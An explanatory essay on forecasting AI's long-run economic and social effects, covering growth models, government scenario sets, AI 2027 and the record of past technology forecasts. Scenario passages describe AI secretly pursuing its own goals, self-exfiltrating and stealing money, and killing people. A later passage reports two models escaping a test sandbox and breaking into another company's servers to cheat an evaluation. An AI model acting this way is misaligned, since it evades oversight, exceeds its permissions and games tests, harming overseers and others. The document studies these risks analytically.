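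The case for explosive growth starts from the shortage of workers. If a factory owner today doubles the number of machines but not the number of people, output less than doubles. If machines could do all the work, doubling the machines would double output, and the owners could use the proceeds to build more machines. Suppose chips and robots worth $1 trillion produce $1 trillion of output a year, the owners reinvest 40% of it, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year.

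The result depends heavily on the price of the machines. In rich economies today, capital is worth roughly three years of output. With that ratio and the same rate of reinvestment, growth would be only about 3%. For growth to be explosive, AI must either make productive equipment much cheaper or keep improving the technology it uses.

Supporters also appeal to history. For thousands of years, more food supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more food, and growth gradually accelerated. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a company can spend its profits on more AI systems that do research. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

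### Weak links and the economists' objections

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones discusses the prospect of much faster growth but stresses "weak links", the slowest necessary tasks, which often limit output. If tasks that take up a tenth of all working time cannot be sped up, output can rise at most tenfold, even if AI does everything else instantly and everyone moves to the remaining tasks.

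| Share of work time that cannot be sped up | Largest rise in output | Annual growth if spread over 74 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 0.9% |
| 10% | 10-fold | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 9.8% |

If 10% of the work can't be automated, output can rise at most tenfold, and only if AI makes the other 90% instant. If AI makes that 90% ten times faster instead, output rises only about fivefold. For automation alone to sustain 30% annual growth until 2100, the work that can't be automated would have to shrink to less than a thirtieth of a second in each 2,000-hour working year.

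One objection is that the list of weak links will change. Robots may learn to wire houses and care for patients, and customers may switch to products that need no human labour. The limits in the table are permanent only if some essential tasks can never be automated or done without. The table is stronger evidence for delays, since each remaining task matters more once AI has sped up the others.

William Nordhaus looked for signs of approaching explosive economic growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If machines were replacing workers throughout the economy, for example, the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that explosive growth was not near. But his data came from before AI could do much office work. If growth accelerates only after machines can replace people at most tasks,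 the tests would give little warning.

Daron Acemoglu estimated a much smaller effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying by an average cost saving of 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

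Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound if those inputs are right, but they describe the AI of the early 2020s. If AI halved costs on 40% of tasks, the same multiplication would give 20%. His estimate also leaves out any effect of AI on research, which is the main reason others expect explosive growth. It is therefore a useful warning about the next few years but provides almost no evidence about 2100.

Rapid improvement in AI could also coincide with modest economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate at first in narrow skills such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the results, than in the broader abilities that most jobs require. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems while hospitals and building sites change slowly.

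Some weak links will exist because people choose to keep humans in control. If a country requires a doctor to approve every treatment and a judge to decide every case, those jobs will limit how much AI can speed up its hospitals and courts. Voters could accept slower growth to keep people in charge of such decisions, or give up that control for faster growth. A growth model can estimate the economic effect of either choice but can't predict which one voters will make.

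## Scenario exercises

Scenario writers describe several futures in which people choose differently, rather than predicting what voters will choose. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener popularised the method in *The Year 2000* (1967), and governments now use it to plan for AI.

### How the UK government built its scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has published two sets of five AI scenarios for 2030. For the first set, in 2023, its staff chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. These were capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. The staff wrote down two plausible extremes for each factor, which gives 32 combinations.

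The team then tested every outcome against every other and discarded implausible or contradictory combinations, a technique called morphological analysis. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the team wrote each as a narrative. Because the experts did not vote on likelihood, their selection does not imply that the five are equally probable or the most probable.

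GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. In the table, a high security score means safer AI, and a high access score means that many companies and countries compete and the public can afford the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
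| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements, and Slow Burn's access score is 3 in its narrative but 2 in an annex. Six factors with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so the set leaves out most possible futures. An important one it omits is a future in which AI is very capable but few people use it. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI leads to more adoption, but acknowledges that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this.

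### Life with assistants in the five UK scenarios

In Slow Burn, AI assistants are about as good as a competent human assistant at clearly defined tasks, and they can deal with people and services on a user's behalf. They still need occasional help, and employers often limit what they may do alone. Many office workers manage several AI agents and check on them through the day. Many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, even though AI is less capable and less widely adopted than in the other scenarios.

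In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but more widespread, because anyone can download cheap models. Businesses give these systems more freedom to act, and criminals can remove their safeguards.

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of the work of a remote office worker, and anyone can get expert help with legal drafting or financial planning. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment is stable, but many workers lose skills and struggle when their AI systems fail. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff quickly, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Managers still approve major decisions but overrule AI less and less.

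In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work. People talk to AI for hours a day and rely heavily on its advice. They formally approve important decisions but seldom understand them. The leading system secretly pursues its own goals.

In GO-Science's scenarios, how much control people keep depends on more than AI capability. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have a capability score of 3, yet people keep much more control in the first. GO-Science assumed that customs and laws would protect human control in one scenario but not the other, so the difference isn't evidence that they will. The comparison does give forecasters something specific to watch, such as how often managers reject an AI system's recommendation.

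### What changed between the UK editions

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government released in April 2025, deliberately left out futures that were mostly favourable. Most of the experts consulted thought government action would be needed to control the risks, and the scenarios had to exclude new UK policy so that officials could test policies against them. GO-Science had also worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

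The 2026 edition still excludes new UK policy. It adds a scenario called Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This scenario replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI, which GO-Science merged into Take-Off because the two overlapped. GO-Science also separated job displacement from AI adoption, so that it could describe a country where nearly everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs.

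The slowest scenario changed the most in substance. In the 2024 edition it was called AI Disappoints, and AI had improved only somewhat since the early 2020s. In its successor, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030. GO-Science now defines a capability score of 1 as substantially better than the systems of 2026, so the set has no scenario for planners who want to prepare for an almost complete halt in progress.

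This definition also affects one of GO-Science's main findings, that AI capabilities will continue to increase. All five scenarios agree on this because the scoring scale allows no other result, so their agreement is not evidence for the finding.

### Testing a policy against the scenarios

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they ask how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third exercise, they introduce a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had trusted.

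Suppose a health ministry plans to give every older person an AI assistant that arranges home care. In Slow Burn, the assistant sometimes gets stuck, so the ministry needs staff who can take over. In Open Frontier, criminals may hijack it. In Transformation Economy, the ministry depends on one of two American suppliers, which could raise its prices. In Take-Off, nobody can be sure the assistant is acting in the patient's interest. A staffed telephone service would help in all four cases, so it is worth funding before anyone knows which scenario is closest to the truth.

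Britain's Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios in a similar way. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and others, and examined the effects on patients, staff and care services. But it treated highly capable AI as a certainty and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Its planners can compare ways of using advanced AI, but they can't test which plans would fail if AI improved more slowly.

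### The Centre for Future Generations' ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios from narrower questions. Its staff began with 25 factors and kept nine that could each be answered yes or no. One was whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement to limit dangerous models. The nine questions allow 512 combinations, which the staff reduced to about ten types of future.

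They discarded some combinations as implausible, such as an all-out AI race between the United States and China without automated AI research. They left out others as less useful to policymakers. For example, they omitted futures in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, although they said such futures are not unlikely. Estimating the probability of misuse by counting the scenarios that include it would therefore give too high a figure.

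The choice of questions also limits what the set can show about human autonomy. The staff considered rapid adoption and job losses but dropped both because they regarded them as consequences of other factors, such as what AI can do and how strongly companies compete. None of the nine questions covers how much people choose to delegate to AI, which could differ greatly between two countries with the same systems, as GO-Science's pairs of scenarios illustrate.

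Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents the results as five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | What AI can do | How people live with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Useful in narrow fields, unreliable on long tasks | In the better ending, AI is an ordinary tool, and small models run on phones |
| Big AI | Handles projects of several hours with guidance | Agents manage groceries and schedules, and replace many apps |
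| Diplomacy | Helps to improve itself, but governments restrict its release | Millions choose businesses that promise human-only service |
| Arms race | Advances quickly in secret military projects | People know that powerful systems exist but cannot use them |
| Take-off | Outperforms people in nearly every field | Leaders approve AI recommendations because they are almost always right |

Big AI shows most clearly how AI can be convenient for individuals without being under collective control. In one ending, people who dislike their American assistant can switch to a European or community-built one that is only slightly worse. In the other, a few companies control the market, and office workers use their products because they have no workable alternative. When the European Union enforces its rules, the companies threaten to leave. An assistant might do a family's shopping equally well in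 both endings, but only in the first could the family or its government refuse the companies' terms.

The UK set leaves out new policies by the British government, but these stories include responses by all the governments involved. In one ending of Diplomacy, countries agree to license advanced AI after a system copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000. Each year they jointly raise the permitted level of capability. The scenario shows how collective control might survive very capable AI, but it depends on a crisis that scares governments into uniting and can still be contained.

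### AI 2027 as a dated forecast

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is closer to a forecast than to a scenario set. It tells one story, almost month by month, about a fictional American company whose AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027. That AI speeds up research, and superhuman AI follows by the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control. In the other, the company races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone.

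Kokotajlo and colleagues supported the story with models of computing power, of growth in METR's time horizon and of the speed-up from automated research. They chose 2027 because it was about the most likely year in their forecasts when they published. Their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought the main events would probably happen after the dates in the story.

AI 2027 gives precise dates, so its predictions can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer, due 23 months after publication, would arrive after about 35 months, in March 2028.

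That date is based on a constant delay, but in the scenario progress accelerates once AI does much of the research. If the acceleration is weaker than in the models, the delay will grow. The people who made the forecast also assigned the grades, which combine very different measures into one percentage.

The larger limitation is that the grading covers only 2025, before the story's most disputed events. A forecaster who expected AI to improve quickly and then stall in 2027 could have earned the same grade. The grade is useful evidence about the pace of AI progress in 2025, but it can't show whether automated research would lead to superhuman AI within months or whether people would keep control of it.

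### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. Without the last step it would be 24%. Every added detail can only make a story less likely or leave its probability unchanged.

Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, because details explain how one event leads to the next. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports a test of this on professional forecasters and planners. In 1982 they asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year, and the typical answer was 0.14%. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together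 with a break in relations, and the typical answer was 0.47%. The combination can't be more likely than the break in relations, because it includes that break.

The problem affects AI 2027 more than the UK scenarios, because it attaches dates to a long chain of events. GO-Science gives no probabilities and expects the real future to combine parts of several scenarios. But its narratives are just as vivid, and an official who spends a day planning for the Transformation Economy scenario may well leave thinking it more likely.

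### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Planners reply that a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. In the case of the health ministry's telephone service, suppose five problems could each disable the care assistants, and each has an independent 10% chance of occurring. A scenario in which all five occur has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, but it can lead the ministry to prepare for a single failure, and the chance of at least one is about 41%.

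This is a good argument for thinking about several futures, but it doesn't show that scenario exercises lead to better decisions. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and that demand is regular. The account of the health department's project describes how staff adapted the scenarios but doesn't identify a decision that improved as a result. Supporters of scenario planning often mention the oil company Shell, whose planners had considered a supply crisis before one happened in 1973. Shell's success is weak evidence unless we also know how many companies wrote scenarios and gained nothing.

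Scenario exercises may help people notice possibilities while making them worse at judging how likely each one is. In experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, had experts on particular countries work through detailed scenarios of those countries' political futures. The experts then found so many outcomes plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

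A government could test whether scenarios improve planning by randomly assigning some policy teams to use them and others to spend the same time on ordinary planning. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used scenarios could then compare how well the plans would work when faced with new problems. Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to use scenarios to look for weaknesses in a plan and to take probabilities from other sources.

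### Scenarios beyond 2040

GO-Science adds a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario and warns that uncertainty grows considerably over that period. In Augmented Growth, the economy could grow by as much as a third during the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, but the customs and laws that kept people involved in most work might weaken. In Transformation Economy, people would probably lose influence as they handed more important decisions to AI, even if the systems remained secure. This resembles gradual disempowerment, in which people collectively lose control as AI replaces them in many small steps.

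Nine of the ten endings in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios finish by 2032. The tenth, the "loss of control" ending of Take-off, has an epilogue that runs to 2196. By then, 220 million people live in protected zones under an AI system that meets all their needs and never lets them leave. They are healthy and comfortable, but have little purpose and no say in how the world is run. The epilogue covers 164 years in a few paragraphs and doesn't explain why the system's goals would stay fixed for so long. It is most useful for showing the difference between welfare and autonomy, since a forecaster who measured only health and comfort would rate this future highly.

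*Work/Technology 2050* (2019), a report by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, presents three scenarios for 2050. In one, governments fail to prepare for automation, and unemployment leads to political turmoil. In another, a basic income frees people from needing a job, and many work for themselves with the help of personal AI systems. The third mixes progress and failure. The scenarios differ largely because of what governments do in the decades before 2050, so they are better suited to comparing policies than to predicting how people will live that year.

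## How earlier long-range technology forecasts turned out

Many technology forecasts with horizons of 20 to 50 years can now be checked. Several researchers have marked each prediction in old collections as right or wrong. Individual forecasters scored from 3% to 100% correct. Much of that range comes from which forecasters the researchers chose and how strictly they marked them.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

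Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, the book that popularised scenarios, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight judges from industry and universities grade the list independently. They used a five-point scale, which Muehlhauser describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016): 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for an innovation that might still happen, 4 for a wrong prediction, and 5 if the judge could not see what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

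This was a fairly strict test. If seven judges gave a prediction a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, it failed.

The judges gave their highest grades to the predictions of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence. About 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field.

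In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The average accuracy was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. They found a similar difference between types of forecast, with those about gathering and processing information doing significantly better than those about physical effects, such as those of new weapons.

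Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends in cost and capability. A forecaster in 1967 could infer from the falling price of computation that most businesses would one day own computers, but not when a computer would hold a conversation, because nobody knew how much computation that would take or what program to run. So although AI is a branch of computing, the good record of computing forecasts supports forecasts of what computation will cost in twenty years much more than forecasts of what AI will be able to do with it.

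### Karnofsky's and Luu's opposite readings

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to grade the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and scored hundreds of predictions. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it.

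Karnofsky reported that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time on predictions for at least 30 years ahead, and Heinlein about 35% of the time. In a 1964 essay about the world of 2014, Asimov correctly predicted that robots would exist but would be neither common nor very good. He wrongly predicted that machines would do nearly all routine jobs better than people could, leaving humanity mostly tending machines and suffering from boredom. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer cancer, tooth decay and the common cold, and in another that people would still be looking for a cure for the cold.

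In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky called the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless. The three writers had put little effort into most of these predictions, and he thought today's AI forecasters, who weigh expert opinion and state their uncertainty, should do better. He thought even a 50% success rate on hard questions would be enough to take seriously the claim that AI could make this the most important century in history.

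Dan Luu, a software engineer, reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist Prediction Methods and Accuracy* (2022). He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the accuracy of predictions whose dates had passed. Ray Kurzweil got 7%, Patrick Dixon 10% and Michio Kaku 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against other people's bold predictions and got 100%.

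Karnofsky and Luu graded different people and used different standards, which can greatly affect the score. Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Luu's figure for a different selection of Kurzweil's predictions was 7%, and a gap that large is hard to explain by the selection alone. A grader who accepts a prediction when something roughly similar exists in a laboratory will pass far more predictions than one who requires the stated product to be in ordinary use by the stated date.

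Karnofsky asked whether the record is so bad that people should stop trying to predict the distant future, while Luu asked which methods work. Luu found that the futurists with poor records tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew only superficially, and seldom examined their past mistakes. The better forecasters knew their subject in depth. Luu thought that work such as Cotra's biological anchors, which depends heavily on guessed inputs, was closer to the futurists' methods than to the better forecasters'.

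His evidence that famous futurists did badly is better than his evidence about why. He acknowledged that he picked the successful forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered the ones whose methods he already admired. The failures of Kurzweil or Kaku are also weak evidence against a particular argument like Cotra's, because readers can inspect its assumptions for themselves. But many people found the failed forecasts convincing at the time, so readers still have a reason to doubt their own judgement.

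### What a share of correct forecasts hides

Suppose that in 1990 Rosa and Viktor each publish ten predictions for 2020, and each gets five right. Rosa predicted things that informed people at the time considered only 10% likely, such as a pocket telephone that translates speech. Viktor predicted things they considered 90% likely, such as email in most offices. A forecaster with no special insight would have got about one of Rosa's predictions right and nine of Viktor's.

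If informed opinion was accurate and the events were independent, a list like Rosa's would contain five or more successes only about one time in 600, and a list like Viktor's would contain five or fewer equally rarely. Rosa seems to have known something her contemporaries didn't, while Viktor chose remarkably badly. Yet a grader who reports only the share of correct predictions gives both 50%.

Graders can seldom tell afterwards how hard a forecast was to make at the time. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody polled experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline for judging Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Arb tried to supply one by rating the difficulty of predictions, but its raters already knew what had happened, and events tend to look obvious in hindsight. The ratings are also open to dispute. Arb lowered its rating of one of Clarke's predictions to 3, although Karnofsky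 thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's predictions still rated 4.

Vague wording causes a similar problem. Albright's judges disagreed most about items such as new techniques for keeping fit or acquiring physical skills. Another item was a home computer that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. By 2000, about half of American households had a computer and most of those were online, but few computers ran anything in the house. Whether this prediction came true depends on how strictly a judge reads "run". Someone judging in 2075 whether AI assistants make "most household decisions" will face the same difficulty unless the forecaster has defined a decision.

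Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so a grader can't tell a confident mistake from a reasonable gamble. Kahn and Wiener came closer than most to providing them. They wrote that, for each of their 100 innovations, one could find a responsible opinion that success by 2000 was very likely, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. As support, he cites their separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave chances between one in six and five in six, so anything on the main list should have been more than 83% likely.

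If Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" meant a probability of 92.5%, and 45% of their items came true, they were extremely overconfident. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Their average penalty would be 0.47. Someone who knew nothing about technology and gave every item 50% would have got 0.25. Kahn and Wiener also stated that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but that is hard to reconcile with the phrase "very likely".

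The record is also biased because people remember forecasters for their successes. In 1900, the *Ladies' Home Journal* published John Elfreth Watkins's predictions for the next hundred years, and journalists still marvel that he predicted worldwide wireless telephones. He also expected the letters C, X and Q to disappear from everyday use and strawberries to grow as large as apples. His article is one of the few detailed hundred-year forecasts that anyone can check, and it survives partly because of what he got right. Karnofsky and Luu reduced this bias by choosing their main groups of forecasters without regard to accuracy. They could not eliminate it, because people kept only the predictions of well-known writers.

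### Political forecasts over 25 years

To avoid these problems, a researcher has to collect precise forecasts with probabilities and then wait. Philip Tetlock did this for political questions in 1988 and 1997, when specialists and generalists estimated the chances of events such as a country acquiring nuclear weapons or a border changing within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

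Specialists in nuclear proliferation predicted it better than generalists did, but specialists in borders had no such advantage. Accuracy also fell faster, the further ahead the forecast was, on questions where expertise had not helped even in the short run. This suggests that if experts on a subject can't beat well-informed outsiders over five years, there is little reason to prefer their 25-year forecasts.

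Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, most countries don't build a nuclear weapon and most borders don't move. Tetlock had found earlier that experts' accuracy on more ordinary political questions declined towards chance after about five years. AI capability has recently changed much faster than borders do. Other parts of the household question, including the age of the population and the housing stock, change more slowly, so forecasts of them for 2050 can be firmer.

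Muehlhauser later surveyed the research on forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), and learned less than he had hoped. Like Kahn and Wiener's list, most collections had imprecise statements, no probabilities and no baseline. He also found it hard to tell how much effort the forecasters had made or whether they had any incentive to be accurate. Very few studies made it possible to tell why some forecasts were better than others. One study in his survey reported an overall accuracy of 37%, about half of Kott and Perconti's figure, but there is no way to tell whether its forecasters were worse or had answered harder questions.

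Some critics object to long-range forecasting altogether. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will come to know, since to predict a discovery in full is to make it. The argument applies especially to AI because AI depends on discoveries. If nobody in 1990 could describe the methods behind today's language models, nobody could use those methods to predict how the models would affect schools or law firms.

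Popper's argument is strongest against detailed accounts of the future. People can sometimes predict that a problem will be solved without knowing how. A chip engineer in 1980 could expect much cheaper chips by 2000 from the trend alone, without foreseeing the manufacturing methods. The argument also doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. A forecaster who gives a wide range of dates for AGI is allowing for discoveries she can't describe, and the range should be wider when more discoveries are still needed.

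### Is advanced AI always twenty years away?

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That capability is close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence, and machines plainly did not have it by 1985. In 1957, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after that prediction.

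In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether mistakes in AI forecasts follow a pattern. They derived dates for human-level AI from 95 of the 257 predictions in a database compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Over a third of these dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters choose such dates because they are soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to them. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

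Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced the apparent similarity between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. After AI Impacts cleaned the data, AGI researchers appeared to expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers did. Predictions made before and after 2000 still placed AI about the same number of years away, but the handful from before 1980 were probably more optimistic.

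The database contains public statements, and people who expect AI in two hundred years rarely write articles saying so. AI Impacts found that the predictions in the database were earlier than those of similar people who answered surveys. The cluster at 15 to 25 years may therefore reflect who makes public predictions more than what researchers believe. The expected wait hasn't stayed constant in AI Impacts' own surveys either, where it has more than halved since 2016.

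A constant gap between the date of a forecast and the predicted arrival of AGI does not prove that forecasters are biased. Suppose AGI needs one unpredictable breakthrough, with a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't happened after twenty years is 0.966^20, or about 50%. A well-informed forecaster would give a median of twenty years in 1965, 1995 and 2025, and be right each time. Critics of the repeated twenty-year forecast need to show that the evidence in those years supported a different number.

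AI forecasts have missed in both directions. Simon expected too much, and the forecasts in AI 2027 ran somewhat ahead of events in their first year, but Todd found that almost everyone underestimated the progress of the past 18 months. Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do at work.

### The One Hundred Year Study on AI

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University is the best continuing record of what AI researchers expect from their field. According to AI100, the idea came from a panel in 2008 and 2009 on the long-term future of AI, which raised questions too large for a single study. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed a century-long programme, and Stanford accepted it in 2014. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a new panel of researchers to assess the state of AI and its effects on people's lives.

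*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) described what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030. The table compares some of its forecasts with the situation in late 2026.

| Field | What the 2016 panel expected | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Home robots | Robots that deliver packages and clean, with cost and hardware limiting them to narrow tasks | Much as expected |
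| Transport | Self-driving vehicles soon commonplace, and city dwellers owning fewer cars | Driverless taxis in some cities, but most people still drive themselves |
| Health | AI that sorts medical images or gives a second check, but probably no fully automated radiology | Much as expected in radiology; the panel did not foresee patients asking general chatbots for advice |
| Education | Much wider use of personalised tutoring software, with teachers still essential | Teachers still essential, but students adopted general chatbots without waiting for schools |

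Transport is the clearest case of excessive optimism. The 2016 panel cited another report's prediction that self-driving cars would be in wide use by 2020. It also imagined a new kind of city, in which people would live further from work because they no longer had to drive there. When the next panel reported in September 2021, Waymo, the leading operator, offered the public rides without a safety driver only around Phoenix. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect driverless cars to provide only a minority of American ride-hailing trips even in 2030.

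The panel was more cautious about home robots, and its reasons have held up well. It pointed to the high cost of reliable mechanical parts, which better software does little to reduce. It said progress in health would depend on gaining the trust of doctors and patients and on removing regulatory and commercial obstacles. These forecasts covered deployment as well as capability, and they were more accurate than the forecast for cars, where the panel seems to have assumed that adoption would quickly follow the technology.

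The panel's largest omission was general-purpose language models. It considered eight areas of life one by one and mostly expected separate systems in each. In 2026 the same chatbot may help a child with algebra, explain a blood test and write a complaint to the landlord. A forecaster who starts from today's list of products can easily repeat this mistake, because a system that does many things does not fit any of the list's categories.

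### What the later panels corrected and missed

The AI100 committee gave the 2021 panel twelve standing questions for later panels to answer again, so that changes could be tracked from one report to the next. AI100 also asked the panel to say what had changed since 2016. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) described substantial advances in language and vision and gave much more attention to harm than the 2016 report had. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist quoted by ActuIA (2021), said the 2016 panel had focused strongly on technical progress and covered risks briefly.

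The 2021 panel still expected too little of AI. It doubted that AI would easily acquire common-sense reasoning, but systems such as ChatGPT soon proved it wrong, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese press report. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired the 2026 panel, said that nobody had foreseen the success of large language models or how fast they would spread.

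*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) had shown that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power. The 2021 panel could therefore have predicted that larger models would get better at predicting text. It could not have used the scaling laws to predict which useful abilities would come with that improvement, so it had reason to be unsure. But it would have been better to forecast a wide range of outcomes than to express doubt about common sense in particular. At a November 2026 talk described in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge revisited the 2021 predictions and asked why insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

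*AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the third panel's twelve main conclusions. None is specifically about home robots, driverless cars, hospitals or schools, where the 2016 panel had looked for change. The third panel instead said that AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach.

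In 2016, the first panel saw no imminent threat to humankind and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with long-term goals of their own. Ten years later, the third panel wrote that dangers once seen as pure science fiction were emerging. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models, without being told to, left their isolated test environment in July and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The incident does not refute the first panel, since the models were pursuing a high test score rather than long-term goals of their own, and humankind was in no danger. But a reader of the 2016 report would not have expected such an event by 2026.

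The economic effects have been smaller than such advances might suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes the panel's judgement that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its impact doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. The 2016 panel had expected AI to replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term. According to Infobae, employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in other jobs. A study by Anthropic found slower hiring of young people but no rise in unemployment, and researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. On this evidence, the 2016 forecast about jobs has not failed, but it could still prove wrong.

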